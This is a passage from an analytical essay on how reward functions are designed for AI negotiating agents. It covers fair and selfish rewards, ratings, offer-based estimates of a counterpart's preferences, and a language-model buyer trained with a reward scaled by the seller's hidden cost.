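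| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% | 6.43 | 6.24 |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% | 6.12 | 5.89 |

The agents' points did not differ significantly. Selfish agents earned more when they reached a deal, but lost that advantage when negotiations broke down. People's points differed, and the effect of the reward depended on the training counterpart. Agents with a fair reward had few breakdowns, whichever counterpart they had trained against. With a selfish reward, training against a tough counterpart halved the breakdown rate compared with the standard agent, and training against an accommodating one produced the highest rate of any agent.

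The hard-trained agent had the highest joint utility, 12.09 points, against 11.91 for the best of the fair agents. The standard errors are between 0.4 and 0.5, so this is a tie. The tie is notable because the hard-trained agent's reward never included the counterpart's points.

### Fewer breakdowns or better deals

People could have gained from the changes because more of their negotiations ended in a deal or because the deals were better for them. The published averages are enough to separate these two effects.

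People averaged 4.70 points against the standard agent and 5.72 against the agent trained with the fair reward and the same counterpart. If only the share of negotiations ending in a deal had changed, from 80 to 95 percent, they would have averaged 5.56. Fewer breakdowns therefore account for about 0.86 of the 1.02-point gain, and better terms for the other 0.16. Against the hard-trained agent, people scored 1.48 points more than against the standard agent, with about 0.59 of that gain coming from fewer breakdowns and 0.89 from better terms. These splits are approximate because the average for deals excludes people who walked away, and they may have received the worst offers.

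So the agent didn't need a reward that included the counterpart's points to treat the counterpart better. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the hard-trained agent learned to give in because an uncompromising counterpart had so often left it with nothing. The fair reward may even have hindered some deals, because it penalizes the agent when the counterpart scores more, while a selfish agent loses nothing by letting the other side have 10 points. In one conversation, a person cared only about the single book. The hard-trained agent took the ball and two of the three hats for 7 points and left the person with the book, worth all 10. The person also got the third hat, which was worth nothing to them but one point to the agent, so even this deal was not Pareto-optimal.

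The hard-trained agent had not become generous. Another person offered it all four hats, which would have given the agent 8 points and the person 10. The agent refused twice and held out for a ball worth 1 point to it and 3 to the person. It ended with 9 points and the person with 7, so joint utility was 16 instead of 18.

It is less certain that the agent learned about people walking away, because no counterpart walked out during its training. It trained against a stubborn program under a message limit, and the caution it acquired happened to carry over to people, who can leave after a single turn. A tough counterpart also changes both how often talks fail and what counteroffers the agent has to answer. The study didn't test an imitator that agreed as readily as before but left when offered too little, which would have separated these effects.

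The participants also had little to lose by refusing a greedy agent, since the lottery paid out 150 dollars, or about 26 cents per conversation. With more at stake, people might agree to deals with the standard agent more often, which would shrink the other agents' advantage.

Chawla and colleagues think the best way to maximize an agent's own score would be to train it against many kinds of counterpart, so that it learns when to concede and to whom. They tried this, but training became unstable once the counterpart was no longer fixed. They suspect the conversations are too short for the agent to tell what kind of counterpart it is facing.

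### Asking the counterpart

When a counterpart's utility is hidden, a designer can also ask the counterpart directly. After each negotiation, Chawla and colleagues asked the person two questions, "How satisfied are you with the negotiation outcome?" and "How much do you like your opponent?", each with five possible answers. People rated the fair agents clearly higher on both. Among the selfish agents, the hard-trained one got the highest ratings, close to those of the fair agents.

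These answers reflect more than the points people earned. Going by the study's test statistics, the choice between a fair and a selfish reward accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in satisfaction but less than 1 percent of the variation in people's points. The hard-trained agent gave people the most points on average, yet it did not get the best ratings. People may have marked the selfish agents down for haggling, since conversations with them averaged between 6 and 9 messages, compared with fewer than 5 for the fair agents.

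The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a yearly contest for negotiation programs, has a Human-Agent Negotiation league in which programs exchange offers and free text with people. According to ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), the 2026 league gave separate awards for individual advantage and subjective evaluation. ANAC's *HAN 2026 Template Documentation* (2026) defines advantage as the agent's utility minus its reserved value, the utility it gets if there is no deal, so it doesn't include the person's utility. The subjective evaluation relied on questionnaires about how people perceived the agents, as Baarslag announced in the call for entries, *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026* (2026).

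In an earlier edition, in 2017, the league had one prize for points and another for likeability, and the top two agents were different in each category. ANAC (2017) lists Lying Agent and Agent Cena as the top two for points, and AgentWotan and Elphaba for likeability.

In the league's 2026 plan, entrants first faced language models that simulated people with various personalities, and only selected agents went on to meet real people. If the simulated people are too agreeable, as the imitator was in Deal or No Deal, the first round favors agents that real people would walk away from.

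The people had reasons to hold out. ANAC's *Call for Submissions* (2026) promises prizes for the best human negotiators and counts only each person's best sessions. The 2025 pilot, which ranked the people and not the agents, similarly kept only the top three scores of anyone who played more than four negotiations in a type of scenario. A frequent player therefore lost only time when a negotiation broke down. The two winners played 177 and 203 negotiations. ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025) reports that between 40 and 49 percent of negotiations ended in agreement, depending on the scenario, compared with at least 75 percent for every agent in the Deal or No Deal study. The tasks and agents also differed, so the scoring rule explains at most part of the gap.

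Unlike points, ratings don't require people to state, or even know, what every possible deal is worth to them. If the experimenter assigns people to agents at random, average ratings also indicate which agent people would rather deal with, which matters when the same parties will meet again.

But a rating is a poor substitute for utility. Two people who both answer 4 may value their deals very differently, so adding ratings to an agent's points would have the same scale problem as joint utility. A rating also covers only the deal that the parties made. The person who took two worthless books from the fair agent may have been fully satisfied, although the agent could have doubled its points without reducing theirs. Likewise, someone who pays 90 dollars for a bicycle may be pleased with the price, not knowing that the seller would have taken 60.

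People also have to guess what a deal is worth to the agent before they can judge whether it is fair. ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation League Briefing* tells players that they will see their own preferences and reserved value, that the agent's preferences are different, and that they can look for clues in its offers. In one of the Deal or No Deal conversations, a person guessed wrong. They offered the agent a book and kept a hat and four balls "to make sure we both get 5", but the book was worth 8 to the agent. The agent kept asking for the hat as well, and the person walked away from a deal that would have given them 5 points.

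In these experiments, the researchers can check ratings against utility because they assigned the people's values themselves. The platform for the 2025 pilot also displayed the sum of the person's and the agent's utility. A company whose agent bargains with real customers has no record of their values. If it trained the agent on ratings alone, the agent could raise its ratings by conceding more or by writing nicer messages. One of the 2026 league's sample programs takes an existing tough strategy and adds ready-made messages to its offers. A designer could easily make those messages friendlier without changing any offer, and the ratings might improve.

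## Replacing the hidden utility with estimates from offers

Every negotiation leaves a record of offers, even when nobody fills in a questionnaire afterwards, and researchers have used that record in place of the counterpart's utility. Some put the offers directly into the reward. Others first estimate from the offers what the counterpart wants, then treat the estimate as the real utility.

### A reward built from observed demands

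In the Nash demand game, two players simultaneously name the amount they each want from a sum of money. If the demands add up to no more than the sum, both players get what they asked for and nobody gets the remainder. Otherwise both get nothing. In *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2022), the sum is 10 Czech korunas, demands are whole numbers from 1 to 9, and the same two players play 60 rounds. They cannot talk, but they see each other's demand after each round.

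The agent receives a reward after every round. With q for the sum, a for the agent's demand and b for the counterpart's, the reward is

(1 − ω) × (agent's profit) − ω × |q − (a + b)|

The profit is a if the demands fit and 0 if they don't. The second term is the gap between what the players asked for in total and what was available. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about using exactly the whole sum. If the counterpart asks for 4, the rewards are:

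| Agent's demand | ω = 0 | ω = 0.5 | ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |

The agent can calculate all of this itself once the round is over, without a simulator. The counterpart's demand can stand in for its utility because both players want money, and a player whose demand fits gets exactly that amount. But the second term ignores how the players split the sum. At ω = 1, a split of 9 and 1 earns the same reward as a split of 5 and 5. The term is also an imperfect measure of waste, since asking for one koruna too many costs the players all ten but counts the same as leaving one unclaimed. (When Guy and colleagues restate the formula case by case, they give a different penalty for excessive demands, so it is unclear which version they simulated.)

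In the table, 6 is the best demand at every weight. The weight still matters because the agent has to choose before it knows the counterpart's demand, and because its choice affects what the counterpart asks for next. The agent therefore learns to predict the counterpart by counting, for each pair of demands in the previous round, how often the counterpart followed with a 1, a 2 and so on. This is a simple form of Bayesian learning, in which the agent revises a prior belief as evidence arrives. If the prior gives each of the nine demands a count of one, and the counterpart has asked for 5 in all three rounds that followed a given pair of demands, the estimated probability of another 5 is (1 + 3)/(9 + 3), or one third.

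The agent uses these probabilities to calculate the best plan for the next ten rounds. It learns only the counts from data and has no policy network to train. With 81 possible pairs of previous demands and only 60 rounds, some counts must stay at their starting values, so the choice of prior affects the agent's estimates.

Guy and colleagues ran five tests. In two of them, the counterpart followed fixed rules based on experiments with people. When money was left over, it raised its demand by a proportional share of the remainder. When the players' demands added up to too much, it cut its own if it had asked for more than half the sum, and otherwise kept it about the same. The results are averages over different values of ω. Two players could earn at most 600 together.

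| Agent | Counterpart | Agent's profit | Counterpart's profit | Rounds with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans, does not learn | Fixed rules | 130.6 | 141.6 | 51.5% |
| Plans and learns | Fixed rules | 180.9 | 184.6 | 66.4% |
| Plans, does not learn | Same as agent | 219.1 | 219.1 | 76.6% |
| Plans and learns | Same as agent | 267.4 | 267.4 | 92.2% |
| Plans and learns, after 30 practice rounds | Same as agent | 282.4 | 282.6 | 97.5% |

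In the first test, the agent knew the counterpart's rules but assumed far more randomness in its behavior than there was. The agent earned less than the counterpart, which was not optimizing anything. Guy and colleagues explain that the agent adjusted its demands to use up the sum, but with a model that could not predict the counterpart, while the counterpart made no effort to use up the sum. At ω = 1, where the agent's reward left out its own profit, the agent earned 218 and the counterpart 269. This was the agent's highest profit at any weight.

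The highest profits came when both players learned, especially after practice. Some of that improvement comes from facing a better counterpart, since two planners without learning already did better than a learner facing a counterpart that followed fixed rules. Learning also made the worst case worse. At the least favorable weights, two planners without learning reached a deal in 67 percent of rounds, while two learners did so in 52 percent. This may be because the counting method assumes that the counterpart's habits are stable, but a learner's habits change.

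### A mixed goal with acceptance as the proxy

When a deal covers several issues, an offer does not show how much it is worth to the party making it. Stern, Kraus and Sarne (2022), in *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation*, built an agent called HerbT+ for negotiations among three parties. Its goal is

β × (average utility of all parties) + (1 − β) × (own utility)

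The average is joint utility divided by the number of parties. The user chooses β between 0 (selfish) and 1 (fully prosocial). Unlike the reward in the demand game, this one can't be computed without the other parties' private utilities.

HerbT+ replaces each counterpart's hidden utility with the probability that the counterpart would accept the deal. It estimates this probability by logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each term of the deal and converts the total into a probability. It treats offers that the counterpart made or accepted as acceptable deals, and offers that the counterpart rejected as unacceptable ones. HerbT+ fits a new model for each counterpart at every turn, starting from random weights and going through the offers in order, so that recent ones have more influence. Stern and colleagues prefer this to updating one model because the agent needs only one good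 prediction, at the right moment, to find a deal that everyone accepts.

The agent then gives every possible deal two scores. With p₁ and p₂ for the two counterparts' acceptance probabilities, the social score is

(own utility + p₁² + p₂²) / 3

Stern and colleagues square the acceptance probabilities to limit the damage from bad estimates. A deal that gives the agent a utility of 0.6 and has acceptance probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.50, compared with 0.63 without squaring. The individual score is the average acceptance probability if the agent's utility is above a threshold that falls over time, and zero otherwise. HerbT+ combines the two scores using β, proposes the deal with the highest total, and accepts any offer that scores at least as well as its next proposal.

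Only the acceptance models are trained, and they learn during the negotiation. Stern and colleagues wrote the other rules by hand, so there is no reinforcement learning. They score the results with the goal formula, using everyone's true utilities.

An earlier version with β = 1 won the joint-utility category at ANAC in 2018. Stern and colleagues then compared HerbT+ with 15 leading ANAC agents, drawing the other parties from a pool of 63. With β = 1, HerbT+ had the highest joint utility in six of seven scenarios and came fifth in the other, the only one with no penalty for delay. It averaged 0.354 against the runner-up's 0.271 in the scenario with the heaviest penalty for delay, but only 0.751 against 0.746 in another. When β was close to 0, the agent Atlas3 did better in most scenarios.

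Much of the advantage came from agreeing quickly. In the scenario with the largest penalty for delay, HerbT+ rejected only about 0.5 percent of the offers it received. Stern and colleagues therefore tested an agent that accepts every offer, which scored 0.345 in that scenario, against 0.358 for HerbT+. Without the penalty, it scored 0.403 and HerbT+ scored 0.475, and four of the other agents beat both. The acceptance models help, but when the penalty for delay is large, an agent can raise joint utility almost as much by letting the other two parties decide.

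A high probability of acceptance also doesn't necessarily mean high utility. A party under time pressure may accept a poor deal as readily as a good one. The imitator in Deal or No Deal agreed to almost anything, so its acceptance probability would be near 1 even for a deal worth nothing to it.

### From offers to preferences in a two-issue example

Other methods estimate how much the counterpart values each term of a deal. Suppose a company buying parts has to agree with its supplier on early or late payment and on slow or fast delivery. The supplier gets a utility of 0.7 from early payment and 0.3 from slow delivery, and nothing from late payment or fast delivery. It makes ten offers, all with early payment. The first four have slow delivery, but the company keeps refusing, so the other six have fast delivery.

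Frequency counting assumes that a party asks most often for what it values most. In the version by Sanchez-Anguix, Tunalı and colleagues (2021), in *Can Social Agents Efficiently Perform in Automated Negotiation?*, the estimated value of an option is

((1 + times offered) / (1 + times offered for the most frequent option))^γ

The exponent γ, which is above 0 and at most 1, reduces the effect of repetition. With γ = 1, the estimates are:

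| Option | Times offered | Estimated value | Supplier's real preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early payment | 10 | 11/11 = 1 | preferred |
| Late payment | 0 | 1/11 = 0.09 | not preferred |
| Slow delivery | 4 | 5/7 = 0.71 | preferred |
| Fast delivery | 6 | 7/7 = 1 | not preferred |

The estimate ranks the supplier's delivery preferences backward because the supplier repeated its concession more often than its original demand. Setting γ to 0.5 raises the estimate for slow delivery to 0.85 but doesn't change the ranking. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues warn that repeated offers inflate the estimates for the terms they contain.

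The agent also needs to know how much each issue matters to the counterpart. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues assume that parties tend to hold firm on their most important issues. Their method divides the offers into consecutive blocks and tests whether the mix of options for each issue has changed from one block to the next. If the counterpart has moved to options with a lower estimated value on some issue, the method counts this as a concession and adds weight to the issues that stayed the same. It adds less weight as the deadline approaches, because late in a negotiation parties may give way on important issues too.

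The supplier never moved on payment, so the weight on payment should go up. But the estimates already rank fast delivery above slow, so the supplier's concession on delivery looks like a gain and the weights don't change. If the supplier had made six offers with slow delivery and four with fast, the ranking would have been right.

Bayesian estimation can avoid this error by taking the timing of offers into account. Albrecht and Stone describe a 2008 method by Hindriks and Tykhonov for negotiations over several issues. The agent lists possible preferences, assigns each a probability, and updates the probabilities after every offer. In our example, the list might have two candidates:

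- **Payment first:** 0.7 for early payment and 0.3 for slow delivery.
- **Delivery first:** 0.3 for early payment and 0.7 for slow delivery.

Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, build on this method. Their agent assumes that the counterpart aims for a certain utility at each point and lowers that target as time passes. The likelihood of an offer is proportional to

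exp(−(U − u′)² / (2σ²))

where U is the utility of the offer under a candidate, u′ is the assumed target, and σ sets how closely offers should match the target. Suppose the supplier offers early payment with fast delivery when the assumed target is 0.8, and σ is 0.2. The offer is worth 0.7 to a payment-first supplier and 0.3 to a delivery-first one, which gives likelihoods of 0.88 and 0.04. If the agent began with even odds, it is now 95 percent sure that payment comes first.

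The agent would be just as sure if a delivery-first supplier had made the same offer because it badly needed the sale. If the agent had assumed a target of 0.35, the same offer would have made it 82 percent sure that the supplier puts delivery first. The offer could come from a supplier that doesn't care much about delivery or from one that cares a lot but is conceding quickly, so the agent's conclusion depends on the concession schedule it assumed.

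### Adding what the parties say

Konishi and colleagues use the parties' messages as further evidence. A language model converts each message into a simple statement, such as "prefers early payment" or "payment is important". The method sets the probability that a party calls an issue important equal to that issue's share of the total weight. If the supplier says that payment is important, the likelihood is 0.7 for the payment-first candidate and 0.3 for the delivery-first one. An agent that was 82 percent sure of the delivery-first candidate would then be 66 percent sure. The method assumes that parties are broadly truthful, so a counterpart could mislead the agent by lying.

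The test was a negotiation among six parties over a sports facility, with five issues and 24 rounds. GPT-4.1 played every party. Of the 720 possible deals, 21 were acceptable to at least five parties, including the two with a veto, and three were acceptable to all six. Each method ran 500 times. The table shows the results when every party used the method. The error is in the lead party's estimates of the others' scores.

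| Method | Mean squared error | All six agree | At least five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers and messages | 159 | 62% | 89% |
| Offers only | 189 | 56% | 92% |
| Language model guesses the scores directly | 163 | 32% | 69% |
| No explicit estimates | – | 37% | 76% |

Adding messages reduced the error by 16 percent and produced more unanimous deals, but slightly fewer deals with at least five parties. When only the lead party made estimates, messages made little difference. Unanimous deals occurred in 46 percent of runs with messages and 45 percent with offers alone.

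The language model's direct guesses were almost as accurate on average as the full method's estimates, but they led to about half as many unanimous deals, fewer than with no explicit estimates. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method helps because its errors are more balanced across parties, but the ranges of error did not differ much, at 99 to 217 with their method and 96 to 238 with direct guesses. Average error may be a poor measure of usefulness here. With three unanimous deals among 720, the agent needs to know which deals meet each party's minimum, and the method does not estimate those minimums.

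### When the agent's offers shape the evidence

HerbT+ and the agents of Konishi and colleagues use estimates of the counterpart's utility to choose offers. Using such an estimate as a training reward adds a feedback problem, because the agent's behavior influences the evidence used to make the estimate.

Suppose the company trains its agent on its own utility plus the supplier's estimated utility. The estimate uses frequency counts and, for simplicity, the correct weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The supplier makes four offers with slow delivery and then one with fast delivery. If the agent accepts the fifth offer, fast delivery has an estimated value of 2/5, so the supplier's estimated utility is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. If the agent stalls until the supplier has repeated that offer five more times, the estimate rises to 1. The same deal is worth 0.7 to the supplier either way. Training would therefore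 encourage the agent to stall whenever the delay lowers its own utility by less than 0.18, and the rising reward would make the agent look more considerate of the supplier.

The reward in the demand game does not have this flaw, because it uses amounts that the players actually demanded. But those demands also depend on the agent's behavior. The fixed-rule counterpart cuts a high demand after a failed round, so an agent can lower that demand by refusing to concede. At ω = 1, the agent's reward is the same whether the counterpart asks for little because it is content or because it has given up.

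The agent's behavior also determines which evidence is missing. If the company never asks for late payment, it learns little about how much early payment matters to the supplier. Stern and colleagues similarly attribute HerbT+'s weaker results when there is no penalty for delay to the other parties sticking to their opening offers until late, which leaves the acceptance models little to learn from.

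Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues have their agent explore before it relies on its estimates. At first it rejects every offer and proposes deals in order of its own preference, starting with the best. It starts aiming for the highest estimated Nash product only after the counterpart has offered a set share of all possible deals. If the counterpart repeats itself too much, the agent instead proposes deals similar to the best offer it has received. Exploring first keeps the agent from relying on too little evidence, but that evidence still comes from a counterpart facing constant rejection.

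Another remedy is to give the agent the estimate as an input and keep it out of the reward. The agent can then learn to ignore a misleading estimate, because the estimate does not affect the reward. Agrawal's (2022) bachelor's thesis, *Improving a Reinforcement Learning Negotiating Agent's Performance*, used PPO to train a network to increase its own utility, and added summary statistics about the counterpart's offers to its inputs, including their estimated value to the counterpart. With all of these inputs, the counterpart's average utility rose from 0.53 to 0.79, while the agent's own barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.81.

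However, the estimates may not explain the gains. A version that added only what the offers were worth on average to the agent itself did about as well, with 0.80 for the counterpart and 0.77 for the agent. Results also varied widely between training runs. Agrawal attributes the gains to agents that conceded more and so reached deals that the basic version missed.

The agent in *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) gives the estimate an even smaller role. Near the deadline, it uses frequency counts to estimate the counterpart's utility, and it proposes the counterpart's best offer back only if that estimate is not too high. An inflated estimate can therefore make the agent lose a deal, but no training reward depends on the estimate. ChargingBoul came second for individual utility in ANAC's 2022 league, 0.001 points behind the winner.

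Designers who use a simulator can avoid the feedback by training on the counterpart's true utility and using estimates only during play, as Li and colleagues did for Deal or No Deal. A company that trains on negotiations with real suppliers can't do this. It could build an estimator from past negotiations and leave it unchanged during training, so that new offers no longer affect what it infers from a concession. But the agent could still learn to draw out offers that the estimator overvalues, and the estimator would become less reliable as the agent behaved less like the negotiators in the old data.

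## A buyer paid by its share of a hidden bargaining range

A simulator sets the counterpart's limit, so the reward can use the exact value instead of an unreliable estimate from the counterpart's offers. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) trains a language model to buy at low prices, using a reward that includes the seller's exact hidden cost. In July, the same group followed it with a seller whose reward uses no hidden information.

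### The seller's cost in the denominator

The buyer is a 30-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3. It haggles over one product at a time with an untrained copy of the same model. Both sides know the list price, but only the buyer knows its budget and only the seller knows its cost. The buyer can send at most six messages. Each message has a private part for reasoning, a part the seller reads, and a formal move, such as an offer, an acceptance or a decision to quit.

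With B for the buyer's budget, C for the seller's cost and P for the price, the reward for a completed deal is

(B − P) / |B − C|

The program clips the result to the interval from −1 to 1. If there is no deal, the reward is 0. If the buyer breaks the message format or proposes a price above its budget, the negotiation ends at once with a reward of −1.

One of the test products is a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24, so the bargaining range is $32.76 wide. Buying it for $30 is $26 under budget and earns a reward of 26/32.76, or 0.79. Buying it for $56 earns a reward of 0, the same as no deal.

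For some products the seller's cost C is higher than the buyer's budget B, and the buyer should walk away. Liu and colleagues write that the penalty for a deal is then between −1 and 0, but it is always exactly −1. The seller never sells below its cost, so the price exceeds the budget by at least C − B. Dividing the budget minus the price by C − B therefore gives −1 or less, and anything less is clipped to −1. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $60, a price of $60 gives −10/10 = −1, and a price of $80 gives −30/10 = −3, which is clipped to −1.

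The penalty therefore doesn't distinguish a slightly bad deal from a terrible one. If all attempts at a product end in bad deals, they all score −1 and the buyer learns nothing from comparing them. But if one attempt ends in a walkout, it scores 0, and training reinforces it because it scored higher than the others. A reward of 0 for both outcomes, which Bergemann and colleagues used in their trade study, would not favor a walkout over a bad deal.

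An attempt to buy an infeasible product can only score −1 or 0, so the average reward on these products gives the buyer's failure rate. Liu and colleagues report an average of −0.438 before training, which means the untrained buyer overpaid or broke a rule in about 44 percent of attempts. The average rose toward 0 during training.

The buyer can receive a graded penalty only if the product is feasible and it accepts a price above its budget without triggering the budget rule. Paying $60 for the cologne would then score −4/32.76, or −0.12.

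### Amazon's lowest price as the seller's cost

*Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024) uses product data from a website that tracks Amazon prices. The dataset covers 930 popular products in 18 categories. Xia and colleagues could not obtain the real costs, so they used the lowest price on record for each product, reasoning that the deepest discount over many years may come close to the cost. They used the highest recorded price as the list price and set every budget at 80 percent of it.

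The lowest price is on average 51 percent of the highest. A product with a list price of $100 would typically have a cost of about $51 and a budget of $80. The cost is above the budget in about 5 percent of cases.

A product's lowest price doesn't show what it cost the shop, which may have made a profit at that price or taken a loss to clear its stock. The buyer's limit is also artificial, since it is the same fraction of the list price for every product, regardless of how much anyone wants the item. Because this fraction is fixed and the buyer sees the list price, the buyer can do well by learning how deep Amazon's discounts usually go, and not only by learning to bargain. Liu and colleagues trained on 802 of the products and tested on the other 128, where the same knowledge is useful.

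The reward formula also comes from Xia and colleagues, who used it only to score finished negotiations. All 14 models they tested as buyers, including GPT-4, had negative totals. Xia and colleagues then used a script to set the buyer's offers, starting at half of the budget and rising in equal steps, while the model only wrote the messages. This raised the share of negotiations ending in a deal from 27 to 89 percent.

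The script also showed that the seller, an older version of ChatGPT, often sold below its cost. When a small model called Phi-2 wrote the messages, the scripted buyer averaged a score of about 2.3 per negotiation, and any score above 1 means the buyer paid less than the seller's cost. A buyer trained against that seller would have learned to exploit this mistake.

For this reason, Liu and colleagues regulate their seller. The program checks each of the seller's replies and intercepts any that would break the format or go below cost. The buyer can then reach a reward of 1 only by paying exactly the seller's cost. The check also uses the hidden cost, so the cost affects training through the seller's behavior as well as the reward formula.

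### From low offers to cheap deals

Training lasted 60 iterations. In each one, the buyer negotiated eight times for each of 64 products, which makes 512 negotiations per iteration. Its instructions, which stayed the same throughout, already told it to spend as little money as possible.

Liu and colleagues divide the training into four phases. The untrained model opened with offers close to its budget, but these dropped quickly in the first 12 iterations. Between iterations 12 and 20 they were so low that sellers kept walking away. Negotiations dragged on, and the average reward stalled because a few very cheap purchases were averaged with many rewards of zero. From iteration 20 to 30 the buyer raised its opening offers slightly and closed more deals. After that its opening offers fell again, but about 90 percent of the feasible negotiations still ended in a deal.

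Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion. Another possible explanation is that the buyer learned how far this particular seller will come down, and when. A test that kept the buyer's moves but removed its dialogue would have separated the two explanations, but they did not run one.

The cologne negotiation fits either one. The untrained buyer opened at $50, told the seller its maximum was $56, and paid $56. The trained buyer opened at $10, and the seller answered that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer tried $25, the seller asked for $35, and the buyer made a final offer of $30, which the seller accepted. The buyer had claimed it could go no higher when it had another $26 to spend. But the seller had already named the eventual price in its first reply, when the buyer's only argument had been a tight budget.

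### Results against larger models and unfamiliar sellers

Each model negotiated four times over each of the 128 test products, against the kind of seller used in training. The surplus share in the table covers only completed deals.

| Buyer | Reward | Deals | Surplus share | Over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, trained | 0.77 | 92.0% | 0.84 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, untrained | 0.01 | 73.4% | 0.24 | 10.4% |
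| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 91.8% | 0.44 | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.34 | 91.2% | 0.37 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.32 | 91.8% | 0.33 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.11 | 79.3% | 0.17 | 2.3% |

The trained buyer closed about as many deals as the best of the larger models, at much lower prices. One of those larger models, Kimi-K2, has about 30 times as many parameters as the trained buyer. But the trained buyer had negotiated about 30,000 times against the same seller, while the seller and this kind of product data were new to the larger models. The comparison also omits Xia and colleagues' scripted buyer, which would have shown how much of the advantage comes from starting low and conceding slowly.

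A seller that the buyer never trained with is a better test of general skill. Against GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer earned a reward of 0.41, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer earned 0.18. But the trained buyer reached a deal in only 75 percent of these negotiations, compared with 91 percent for GPT-5.4, so more of the possible gains went to neither side.

The paper reports 0.41 as both the trained buyer's reward and its surplus share per completed deal. These figures aren't quite consistent, because a quarter of the buyer's negotiations earned nothing. If 0.41 is the share per completed deal, the reward should be about 0.31, which is still well above 0.18.

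Liu and colleagues also instructed the seller to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost everything. Against the begging seller, the trained buyer earned a reward of 0.70 and GPT-5.4 earned 0.38. Against the insulting seller, the trained buyer earned 0.50. GPT-5.4 earned 0.13 according to the paper's summary but 0.23 according to its detailed results, so the trained buyer earned roughly two to four times as much. Against the stubborn seller, the trained buyer earned 0.12, while GPT-5.4 earned almost nothing according to both the summary and the detailed results.

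All of these tests changed the seller's model or manner but kept the Amazon prices. They show that the buyer's approach works on other sellers, but not that it would work where costs relate differently to list prices. The scores are also all shares of the range, and without dollar totals we can't tell whether a buyer trained simply to save money would have saved more.

### What dividing by the hidden range does

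The offer that maximizes the buyer's surplus share can differ from the one that maximizes its profit, as the bicycle buyer's choice between 70 and 96 showed. The difference is easy to calculate when the buyer can offer any price. Suppose the buyer's budget is 1, the seller's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer makes a single offer p. The seller accepts if p is at least its cost, which happens with probability p.

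A buyer that maximizes money gains 1 − p from each deal, so its average gain is p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.5, where the buyer gets a deal half the time and gains 0.25 on average.

A buyer that maximizes surplus share divides each gain by 1 − C. Its average reward is

(1 − p) × ∫₀ᵖ dC/(1 − C) = −(1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The maximum is where ln(1 − p) = −1, which gives p = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

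| Offer | Deals | Buyer's average gain | Average surplus share | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.347 | 0.125 |
| 0.63 | 63% | 0.233 | 0.368 | 0.200 |

The buyer trained on surplus share closes more deals but earns about 7 percent less money, because dividing by the range gives extra weight to sellers whose cost is close to the budget. A saving of 0.1 is a tenth of the range if the seller's cost is 0, but half of the range if it is 0.8. To win these narrow deals, the buyer has to offer every seller more. The seller gains most from this, and joint utility rises from 0.375 to 0.43, out of a possible 0.5, even though the reward gives the buyer no credit for the seller's gains.

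A buyer with six messages faces a milder version of this tradeoff, because it can start low and raise its offer after a refusal. It still has to decide how high to go before it runs out of messages.

The example assumes that training maximizes the average reward as written. If training instead normalizes rewards within each group, the factor 1/|B − C| cancels, as it did for the bicycle buyer, and a reward in dollars would give the same updates. This holds as long as a group contains only deals within the budget and deadlocks, which score 0.

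But that does not make the buyer maximize dollars. Suppose the one-offer buyer can offer only 0.3 or 0.5. The 30 percent of sellers with a cost below 0.3 accept either offer, so the buyer does better with 0.3. The 20 percent with a cost between 0.3 and 0.5 accept only the higher offer, and the rest refuse both. Because normalization gives both kinds of seller equal weight, training favors the offer that works better against the larger group, and the buyer settles on 0.3. On average, that offer gains less money than 0.5 would (0.21 against 0.25) and a smaller share of the surplus (0.25 against 0.35).

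The hidden cost matters again when any attempt in the group receives the fixed penalty of −1, which doesn't scale with the range. Suppose a buyer with a budget of $100 makes four attempts to buy a product. It pays $80 in the first and $90 in the second, fails to reach a deal in the third, and breaks a rule in the fourth.

| Attempt | Reward if the cost is $80 | Normalized | Reward if the cost is $20 | Normalized |
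|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys at $80 | 1 | 1.18 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Buys at $90 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.125 | 0.57 |
| No deal | 0 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Breaks a rule | −1 | −1.52 | −1 | −1.70 |

The buyer did the same things in both cases, but the update discourages the deadlock if the hidden cost is $80 and reinforces it if the cost is $20. In money terms, a violation counts as a loss equal to the whole bargaining range, which is $20 in the first case and $80 in the second. The $80 loss lowers the average so much that a deadlock scores above it. This effect should have faded early in training, since the buyer almost stopped exceeding its budget within the first few iterations.

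Clipping matters even less. On a feasible product, it changes the reward only if the buyer overpays by more than the width of the range. On an infeasible product, it replaces every deal's reward with −1, which removes the hidden cost from the formula.

Whether any of this cancellation happened depends on the software. Liu and colleagues say they used GRPO, which in its original form divides by the standard deviation, but they don't give their formula. They ran it through Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines. According to the company's *Tutorial 402*, its library subtracts the group's mean and intentionally leaves out the division, as Dr. GRPO does. The reference page for the function, *tinker_cookbook.rl.compute_advantages*, also mentions only subtracting the mean.

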